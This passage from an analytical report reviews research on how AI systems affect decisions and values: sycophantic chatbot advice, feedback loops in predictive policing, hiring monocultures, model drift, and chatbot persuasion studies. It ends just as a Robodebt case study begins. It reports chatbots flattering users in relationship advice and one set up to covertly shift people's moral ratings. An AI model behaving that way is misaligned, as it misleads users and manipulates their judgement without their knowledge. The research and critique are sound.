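Being less willing to apologise is not always a moral failure either. Forum users had judged the author to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but the researchers heard only one side of the real ones, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A chatbot that told a bullied employee to make peace with his manager would score well on repair. The study also measured intentions, not whether anyone later apologised.

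### Friends, warnings and retraining

People without a chatbot often take their quarrels to a friend, who may flatter them too. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to the journal Science in which Shaoshuai Meng raised this point and argued that popular forum comments and expert replies may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's team defended comparing chatbots with uninvolved strangers because many users see AI as a neutral outside source. They also got similar results using judgments from paid online workers, but acknowledged that the difference between chatbots and people closer to the user might be larger or smaller.

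Both sides have a point, because the right comparison depends on what the chatbot replaces. It may make little difference to someone who would otherwise have asked a loyal friend, but someone who wanted an outsider's opinion gets something worse than they think. A friend may also know the other person, remember past quarrels and have to live with the consequences of bad advice.

Warning users about flattery doesn't seem to stop it from influencing them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation, and its stronger versions warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but had no clear effect on how right people felt or how willing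 they were to make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. But if a label lowers trust in the chatbot and people still believe its advice, the label protects the company more than the user.

Changing the model is more promising, though the evidence so far comes from a model developer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers 37,657 conversations in which users sought guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Anthropic then changed its training data and reports that the sycophancy rate in relationship guidance halved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

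To measure the improvement, Anthropic gave its models real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and graded the new replies. The test is demanding, but the company designed it and ran it on its own models. The classifier checked, for example, whether the model pushed back and kept its position when the user objected. It had only the user's account of the quarrel, so it could identify replies that gave in too easily but could not determine whether the user was right.

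## How errors feed back and spread

Most of the mistakes described so far affect one decision at a time. But a small error can grow through a feedback loop, in which the decisions it causes become the data for later advice. It can also grow because people who work with a biased system gradually become more biased themselves. And if many employers use the same system, a mistake may get an applicant rejected from every job she applies for instead of just one.

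### Records that follow the patrols

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police happen to have 55 recorded incidents for the first and 45 for the second. They always send their patrol to the district with more records, and each round it finds 10 incidents. After ten rounds, the police have 155 records for the first district and 45 for the second, and the first district's share has risen from 55% to 77.5%. Every record is true, but a patrol in the second district would have found just as much crime, and the police can't learn this because they never go there.

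In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this problem in Oakland, California. They compared the city's drug arrests in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and population data. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, which sold predictive policing software. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

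Lum and Isaac simulated feedback by assuming that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding those incidents to its data. The algorithm's forecasts then became increasingly concentrated on the areas it had already targeted. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary from Lum's organisation, HRDAG, explains that the estimate of drug crime also assumes people commit it where they live. The loop doesn't require software. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that human analysts often used the same records to decide where to send patrols, with unequal results.

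### Why the loop runs away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a simple mathematical model of this feedback in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In the model, the police draw a ball from an urn to decide where to patrol. Each ball represents a recorded incident, and its colour shows the district. They put the ball back and, if the patrol finds a crime, add another of the same colour.

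If both districts have the same crime rate, their long-run shares depend only on the starting records and luck. If the records start at 55 and 45, the first district's share would end up at 55% on average, and usually between 45% and 65%. On average, the original error stays the same size however many patrols are sent.

The result is worse if the crime rates differ even slightly. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the second district should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them.

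Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding more records from the places that police visit most. Suppose 90 of every 100 patrols go to district A and 10 go to district B, and each patrol finds one incident. The records show 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, although the districts have the same amount of crime. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves 9 from each. If B had twice as much crime as A, its 10 patrols would have found 20 incidents and 18 records would remain, giving the correct ratio of two to one. A department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

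In a simulation of the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. It ended up with 100% without the correction and about the right share with it. The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a police department could use it even if the software were secret. But it doesn't work for the two districts in the opening example, because a district that never gets a patrol has no records to keep. The correction works only if the police visit every district at least occasionally.

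Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where patrols go. If the Oakland model gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes, the paper's formula puts the first area's share at about 60%, which is slightly wrong. This result assumes that reports reflect the true crime rate in each area. Ensign and colleagues accept that reports often don't, and that the correction might then fail.

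### What happened on real streets

The Oakland results are simulations, but Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analyzed arrests from a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol. A random draw decided whether the map came from an algorithm or from a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same for both sets of areas in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's areas in the third.

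Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the method they were testing, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing. The comparison suggests that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did, though it doesn't show that arrests under either were fair.

It is also weak evidence against feedback loops. The algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, whereas drug arrests depend on police looking for drugs. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be justified for a system that uses arrests. Officers also switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so a loop that took months to develop could have affected the crime records used for both.

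Some evidence from outside policing shows that software can distort its own data. Lum and Isaac describe Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from Google searches and consistently overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. This was only part of a loop, because the flu forecasts didn't cause the suggestions. The mathematics of runaway loops is therefore better established than any estimate of how often they happen.

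### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them. Courts learn whether defendants reoffend only if they release them, and employers see how well people work only if they hire them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose that 90% of borrowers in each of two towns, North and South, would repay, and that a bank lends wherever it estimates the repayment rate to be at least 85%. It begins with ten loans in each town. All ten borrowers repay in North, but only eight do in South, which is bad luck (the chance of eight or fewer is 26%). The bank keeps lending in North, and its estimate there falls from 100% towards the true figure. It stops lending in South, so it gets no new data and its estimate stays at 80%. Further lending corrects estimates that are too high, but an estimate low enough to stop lending is never corrected.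 An audit of the bank's loans wouldn't reveal the problem, because the people it refused have no repayment record.

Hiring models can have this problem from the start. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants, trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. Such a model has no information about how well applicants the employer rejected would have done in the job.

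As with benefit claims, random checks would help. The lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would refuse. A court can't do this so easily, because a defendant it releases as an experiment might hurt somebody. A bank manager without a computer could also stop lending in South after two bad loans, but a manager at another bank might have had better luck there and still be lending.

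### People who learn a model's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether biased AI systems make their users more biased, in a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image model on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

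The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. Suppose 53% of the answers are "more sad" but the answers are unrelated to the faces. A model then does best by always answering "more sad", which matches 53% of the answers. If the answers mostly follow the faces, the model matches more of them by using the faces. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the model on different sets of answers.

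| Answers used for training | "More sad" in the training answers | "More sad" in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct except for 3% | 53% | 53% |
| Participants' own (63% correct) | 53% | 65% |
| Random | 53% | 100% |

Officials' past decisions are often inconsistent too, so a model trained on them could end up more prejudiced than the officials were.

Another 50 people then did the task with the model's help. They answered first, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the model, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the model, they chose it in 56.3% of their initial answers overall and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for that set, so they weren't simply copying it. This is a problem for human oversight, because recording one's own view before seeing the advice is otherwise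 a sensible precaution, but it doesn't protect against bias learned from earlier cases.

People who worked with human partners showed no significant change, going from choosing "more sad" 50.6% of the time to 51.5%. Those partners were less biased than the model, which partly explains the difference. But participants also trusted the model more, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with it and 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers described the model as a person, participants still became more biased, but less so, reaching 55.3% in the last block. Human answers labelled as AI had a similar effect, at 54.6%.

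The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equally strong effects from both.

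Pictures can also have this effect. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. After participants saw some of these pictures, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

These experiments measured judgements, not moral values. Nobody trained a second model on the answers of people whom the first had influenced, so the bias might have kept growing or levelled off. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the effect lasts. An official who uses a system every day for years has more time to absorb its bias, but also more chances to notice its errors.

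### Ten employers, one model

If each of ten employers rejects a share *r* of applicants and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is *r*^10. If they all use the same model and threshold, the chance is *r*.

| Share that each employer rejects | Rejected by all ten, independent decisions | Rejected by all ten, identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.02% | 42% |
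| 75% | 5.6% | 75% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |

Real employers fall somewhere in between. Ten managers who read the same weak application will often all rightly reject it, so repeated rejection doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

Bommasani and colleagues measured repeated rejection in 4 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and on average the models did not recommend 42% of applicants for a position. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation at all, well above what chance would produce. One reason may be that pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application a person made in that time.

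In a simulation where every applicant applied for every position, the software recommended each of them at least once, including those it had rejected everywhere they actually applied. But applicants would have needed to send 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 test applications to 108 large American firms and found almost exactly as many repeated rejections as independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that shared algorithms changed the pattern. That is plausible, but test applications probably differ less in quality than real ones, so fewer of them would deserve rejection everywhere. The pymetrics data also don't show how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs.

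Combining results across employers can hide unfairness between groups. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Under American guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination if the gap is statistically significant. The overall ratio is above that threshold, but Bommasani and colleagues found gaps against Black applicants that met both criteria in 10.6% of the positions they could test. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

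### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying models from different companies may not prevent their errors from falling on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) reports that when decision-makers' models share training data, the same people are more likely to get bad outcomes from all of them. Language models from different companies learn from many of the same public sources.

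*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even if different companies had built them. In a simulation with real CVs, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen independently at random. Some of those rejected may have been a poor fit for the job.

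In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between pairs of invented candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the other one. If the models had chosen at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before they were trained to act as assistants and 17.3% afterward.

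Most of that increase came from greater agreement about skills and experience, which is what employers want. But the further training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. The trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. All ten were fairly small open models judging short profiles, so the figures may not apply to larger commercial models reading full CVs.

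### When is uniformity a problem?

A shared model can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's staff would independently rank her first 80% of the time and last otherwise. A shared model would rank her first 85% of the time and last otherwise. If both firms use the model, they both miss her 15% of the time. If they rely on their own staff, the second firm usually spots her when the first doesn't, and both miss her only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

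*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model. But a small loss in overall welfare can still be disastrous for the few people who bear it.

Creel and Hellman warned in 2022 of "algorithmic leviathans" that shut people out of a whole sector. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that Creel and Hellman object to this exclusion even if the people excluded don't belong to any one race or sex. In later work, Creel argues that those people could reasonably reject such a system if there were a cheap alternative, and she suggests that firms add some randomness to their choices.

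Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether or not the firms use the same ranking, and someone who narrowly loses one job is next in line for another.

Their reply is convincing about the number of people without jobs, but less so about loans, because lenders don't have a fixed number of loans to give out. If one bank refuses a borrower, the next bank is no more likely to accept her. Ten identical banks will all refuse her, whereas one of ten different banks might accept her. With jobs, it also matters whether the same people miss out each time. If every firm uses the same ranking, one person could be unemployed for years, while different rankings would probably spread shorter spells of unemployment among more people.

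Uniformity is an advantage when the shared judgement is right. If a model correctly identifies a dangerous combination of drugs, every hospital should get the same warning.

Job applicants can also benefit when all firms use one model. In Kim's simulated market, this made successful applicants more likely to get a job they wanted, because the strongest candidates received several offers and could choose among them. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random, so people without the time to apply widely were at less of a disadvantage.

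A shared model is also easier to repair. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination is easier to trace when every outcome depends on one ranking. If the maker of the hospital software that Obermeyer studied changed what the software predicts, every hospital using it could benefit, whereas retraining thousands of doctors would take years. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many algorithms into one that everybody uses, which could match or beat using them separately, though they doubt whether this is practical.

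An employer can't tell from its own records whether other firms are rejecting the same people. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard tests on different firms' models and measure how closely their biases match.

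## Value drift in systems, organisations and users

Value drift occurs when the values that a decision process serves change gradually without anyone deciding to change them. A software update can alter what the advice favours, and an organisation can start pursuing a score and forget the goal behind it. The people who take the advice can also come to care about different things or lose some of their skill at moral judgement. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments showed a similar change when they picked up a model's bias, although nobody measured their moral values.

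### When the system changes

A hospital might use a language model to help choose between kidney patients, and its software supplier might switch from Gemini 2.0 Flash to a DeepSeek model to save money. Going by the priorities Dickerson's team found, the deciding factor would then change from drinking to age, and the hospital might never find out.

Updates to a single model can have similar effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) lists several recent measurements. Naser traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used the same model name both times, but the provider can assign that name to a newer version at any time. A deployer who changed no settings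 could therefore end up with a model that gives different advice.

Requesting a fixed version of a model may not be enough to keep its behaviour from changing. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured a fixed version twice, seven weeks apart. One component of its bias in answering moral questions had halved, while another was the same to three decimal places. The researchers found no notice of a change from the provider and could not tell from their data what caused the drop.

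Language models also vary by chance, so a raw count of changed answers overstates drift. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version of a GPT model gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another. At 7%, a benefit office that reran 200 test cases after an update should expect about 14 different answers even if the update had changed nothing. Forty different answers would be a reason to investigate, and so would 14 that all went against the claimant. The office would have to measure this background rate for its own model, because rates differ between models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that Claude gave the same answers to identical prompts at least 97.5% of the time over two to four weeks, while a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time over a few days.

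Some of these changes are deliberate, such as Anthropic's retraining of Claude to flatter people less. But a deployer who didn't know about the retraining would still be giving advice based on different priorities from those it had tested.

A system can also drift when its software stays the same but the people it scores change. The example benefit office had 200 wrongful claims among 10,000, and its model flagged 100 of them along with 400 honest ones. Suppose wrongful claims fall to 100 and the model's error rates stay the same. The model now flags 50 wrongful claims and about 404 honest ones. The office agreed to put four honest people under suspicion for each wrongful claim it caught. It now puts about eight under suspicion, a ratio that may still be worthwhile but that the office never agreed to.

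### When the score becomes the goal

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Suppose managers at the benefit office start judging the fraud team by precision, which was 20% before wrongful claims fell. The team raises the threshold so that the model flags only the 100 most suspicious claims, of which 40 are wrongful. Precision doubles to 40%, but the office catches 40 wrongful claims instead of 100. It also suspects 60 honest people instead of 400, so the new policy may be better. However, the team chose it to raise precision and would have done so regardless of how it affected claimants.

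If the office, like the DWP, counted every refusal as a correct referral, the team could also reach its target by refusing more doubtful claims, whether or not the claimants had committed fraud.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls value capture. A person or institution starts with rich values that are hard to put into words, adopts a simplified, usually numerical version from outside, and ends up reasoning from that version. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps. Under Goodhart's law, the benefit office still wants to pay the right people, so it can notice that the number has stopped helping. After value capture, the office treats a rising score as success in itself. This can happen even if the measure stays accurate, because the office loses sight of whatever the measure leaves out, such as patience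 with a confused claimant.

Organisations also drift when they use a tool for a new purpose. Wisconsin's supreme court acknowledged in the Loomis case that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing. The state's corrections department used it to decide on treatment, supervision and parole. A threshold that is reasonable for choosing a treatment programme can be indefensible for setting a prison sentence.

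There is little evidence on how often this happens. Nguyen's argument is philosophical, though it draws on research into American law schools that changed their priorities to suit published rankings. That research makes it plausible that an institution can let a number replace its values, but rankings create public pressure that an internal risk score doesn't. To measure drift in a benefit office, a researcher would need a record of what its staff cared about before the office introduced the software, and few offices are likely to have one.

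### Losing the skill of moral judgement

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argues that moral judgement is a skill that people develop and keep through practice. An official who decides hardship cases every week learns which details matter and learns to recognise when a claimant is too ashamed to mention something. If software settles most of those cases, she gets less practice and may judge the rest badly, even if she cares about fairness as much as before. Vallor calls this loss of skill moral deskilling, and it would also make human oversight less effective.

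The argument is plausible but has little evidence. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate this literature. The one classroom study it describes was only quasi-experimental and found a modest link between AI and students' development. A convincing test would have officials decide a set of difficult cases unaided, before they got an AI tool and again some years later, and compare their decisions with those of officials who never had one.

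Vallor also thinks technology can build moral skill, if people design and use it with that aim. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes a structured activity meant to train the ethical judgement of people who oversee AI. It reports greater engagement and better moral reasoning in three pilot studies. The pilots mainly tested whether the activity was workable, so they are weak evidence that participants would make better decisions at work.

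### A chatbot told to change people's minds

Researchers know more about short-term changes in what people judge to be wrong or important. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people with an average age of 23 at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight descriptions of questionable conduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again.

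For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act with the participant and tried to shift their rating without disclosing this. If the first rating was above 5, it raised mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or harm that could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it raised more serious considerations, such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, participants made small talk with a second chatbot about topics such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

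| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Pushed towards leniency (26 people pushed both ways) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed towards strictness (the same 26) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk (all 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed and had not returned to their earlier level two weeks later. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values and that the effect strengthened over time. The strengthening is doubtful, because in their own data the ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those straight after the chat.

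Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, which the team takes as a sign that they didn't notice the influence. This evidence is indirect, because people can notice that someone is trying to influence them and still like that person. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoer deserved. Pushes towards leniency made no significant difference, and pushes towards strictness made a significant difference only at the follow-up.

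### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but chance would have the same effect, known as regression to the mean. Someone who gives the manager an 8 may usually think he deserves a 7 but feel harsh that day. On another day, they will probably give a lower number, with or without a chatbot.

The size of the effect depends on how consistent people are. Let *m* be the average rating and *r* the correlation between people's first and later ratings of the same act. If the ratings are equally spread out on both occasions and nobody tries to persuade anyone, then

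expected later rating = *m* + *r* × (first rating − *m*)

The 47 people's first ratings averaged 6.06. If *r* were 0.5, a first rating of 7.48 would fall to about 6.8 and one of 3.19 would rise to about 4.6. The actual ratings after two weeks were 6.8 and 4.7. The study doesn't report *r*, so the match may be a coincidence, but fairly ordinary inconsistency could account for the whole two-week result.

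The small-talk condition's average barely moved, but this doesn't rule out regression towards the middle, because the average combines high and low ratings. If the high ones fall and the low ones rise, the changes can cancel out. The team's overall persuasion score has the same weakness. It remained significantly higher for the persuasive chatbot after two weeks, but it counts any movement towards the middle as persuasion in that condition and lets opposite movements cancel out in the small-talk condition.

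Teng and colleagues check for regression in a supplementary analysis that splits the small-talk ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Straight after the chat, only the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved, and they differed significantly from the matching small-talk ratings in both directions (*p* = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). Regression therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect. After only five minutes, participants probably remembered their first answer.

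The two-week result is much less secure. By then, the high small-talk ratings had also fallen significantly (*p* = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed the same. The team interprets this as lasting persuasion, but the small-talk ratings may have fallen to the same level later. Suppose both groups start at 7.5. The chatbot group drops to 7.0 immediately and stays there, while the small-talk group stays at 7.5 on the day and drifts down to 7.0 by the follow-up. The supplementary analysis would find the same pattern, even though the chatbot would have made no difference to the ratings after two weeks. To distinguish these explanations, the team would need to compare the change from first rating to follow-up in the split groups, but it doesn't report that test. For the low ratings, even the comparison it does report was not significant (*p* = 0.12).

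The team suggests that AI persuasion may last longer than conformity to other people, which faded within about three days in earlier research. That comparison is premature if the two-week effect may not exist.

A better experiment would choose the direction of each push by coin toss. Regression would then affect both groups equally, and any remaining gap would be due to the chatbot. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) comes closer to this design. It assigned 124 people to conditions, some with a language model programmed to take a particular moral outlook, and measured their judgements three times over three weeks. A better experiment would also replace the small talk with a balanced discussion of the same act, because thinking about a nepotistic manager for five minutes might change someone's rating without any persuasion.

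### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested help from a chatbot with no secret instructions to change users' minds, which is the kind most people consult about a dilemma. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from online forums, one after another, and asked them to write advice on each. In one, a person has to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live. In another, a 23-year-old who pays half his family's rent and looks after a disabled sibling has signed a lease two hours away.

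For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to act as thinking partners and never to recommend a choice or promote a value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody had AI help with the first or third dilemma.

After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire on values, which asks how much they resemble people with various priorities. The main score was the importance they gave to personal values (such as achievement and independence) minus the importance of social ones (such as security and care for others). The team first subtracted each person's average answer, so that the score reflected priorities rather than a habit of ticking high numbers.

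Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who talked to a model shifted towards personal values by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. In standard deviations (Glass's *d*), the shifts were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. By the third dilemma, a few minutes later, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was significant.

Participants mostly placed more weight on achievement and status, while the importance they gave to other people changed little in their raw answers. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models share a Western, individualistic slant, which would explain why participants shifted in the same direction with all three, but they didn't test this. Liking the chatbot didn't predict who shifted. Participants' advice also echoed the words and ideas of their own conversations, though the advice didn't become more alike across the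 group.

Those who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those given the fixed text, so the shift might come from thinking about it for longer. The researchers also didn't score which choice the advice favoured. A participant could have reported more interest in achievement and still told the 23-year-old to stay at home. Even if the shift affected the advice, that needn't be a moral failing, since a young man who supports his whole family may well be giving his own interests too little weight.

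A shift that fades within minutes can still affect a decision made before it fades. Suppose an official consults a chatbot before each hardship case, and its effect on her wears off every time she leaves her desk. She would decide every case under the same temporary influence, even though her values hadn't drifted and a questionnaire at the weekend would show no change. Nobody has tested whether the effect recurs, weakens or builds up with repeated use.

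### Handing over moral judgement in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such influence outside the laboratory. The team, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One category, "value judgment distortion potential", covers conversations in which users leave moral judgements to the AI. In a moderate case, a user might say "tell me if I'm a good person", and in a severe one, "I only trust your ethical guidance".

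In Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to distort users' values, 1 in 210 had moderate potential and 1 in 70 had mild potential, or about 2% in total. Users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong?", often about a partner, and rarely pushed back when the model answered with verdicts such as "toxic" or "manipulative". When distorted beliefs and actions are also counted, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% for software development.

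These rates describe opportunities for users' values to change, and no actual change was detected in the main sample. That isn't very reassuring, because the method could detect a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and people who have absorbed someone else's values don't usually complain about it. The study therefore can't show whether chatbots change people's values often or rarely.

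The classifications are also rough. Over 95% were within one severity level of a human's rating, but with only four levels, a classifier could rate every moderate case as severe and still be within one level. The sample covers one company's users. The researchers also saw only single conversations, whereas drift would show up in how a person's questions and opinions changed over months.

In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for every kind of distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The team can't say why, but users may have grown more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users approved of conversations with this potential more often than average, so a developer that trains on approval could make the problem worse. But approval was below average where users showed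 signs of having acted on the advice or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, often with regret.

### Loss or learning?

People also change their values for good reasons, and a definition of harm that covered every such change would count teaching ethics as harm. Sharma and colleagues test for authenticity, meaning whether a judgement reflects the person's own deeper values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest talks to an AI about a plan to clear it and, without noticing, comes under pressure to put economic needs first. On this view, losing a skill is a harm only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Someone who has satellite navigation is not harmed in this sense by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

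Authenticity is a reasonably good test for decisions about one's own life, but a poor one for officials' decisions. An official who distrusts market traders may do so authentically. If years of using an impartial tool gradually removed that distrust, his decisions would reflect his own values less but would be fairer to the traders. Officials are supposed to serve the purposes of the scheme they work for, so a better test is whether a change brings their decisions closer to those purposes.

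How the change came about also matters. People who have learned something can usually name the consideration that changed their minds, and others can then examine it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people even when it came without an argument, which looks more like deference than learning. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 dilemmas, found that unexplained advice had less effect, while advice with reasoning was about as influential as social pressure from other people. The reasoning may not explain all of that influence, since many participants who received it mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority, including its supposed freedom from emotional bias.

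Teng's chatbot is harder to judge. It raised points that a good teacher might raise, and some participants may have ended up with more considered views. But it argued against whatever they had said first, so it would defend the nepotistic manager to one person and criticise him to another. Participants did not get its honest assessment, because it was set up not to give one. One fair test, which the study does not report, would be to tell participants how the chatbot had chosen its side and ask whether they stood by their new ratings.

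Organisations can apply a similar test to their software. The maker of the hospital algorithm changed whom the score favoured when it replaced predicted cost with a mixture of health and cost, but it did so after an audit and for reasons it could explain. An unannounced update that happened to make a chatbot fairer to benefit claimants might help them just as much, but because nobody had chosen that improvement, nobody would be checking whether the next update removed it.

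## What investigators found in four public failures

Experiments usually isolate one mechanism at a time, but in a working agency several operate together. Official inquiries show better how they combine, because investigators can read internal documents and question the people involved. Three scandals over public benefits, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, left records of such inquiries. In a fourth case, Amsterdam built a welfare-fraud model meant to avoid such a scandal.

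The Australian and Michigan systems could settle a case without any official considering it, so they were closer to automated decision-making than to decision support. But an official who only approved whatever the system produced would have let the same errors through.

### Robodebt's averages

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government ran an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Recipients had reported their earnings for each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and checked for differences between the result and what the person had reported.

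Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on the benefit, correctly reporting no earnings.

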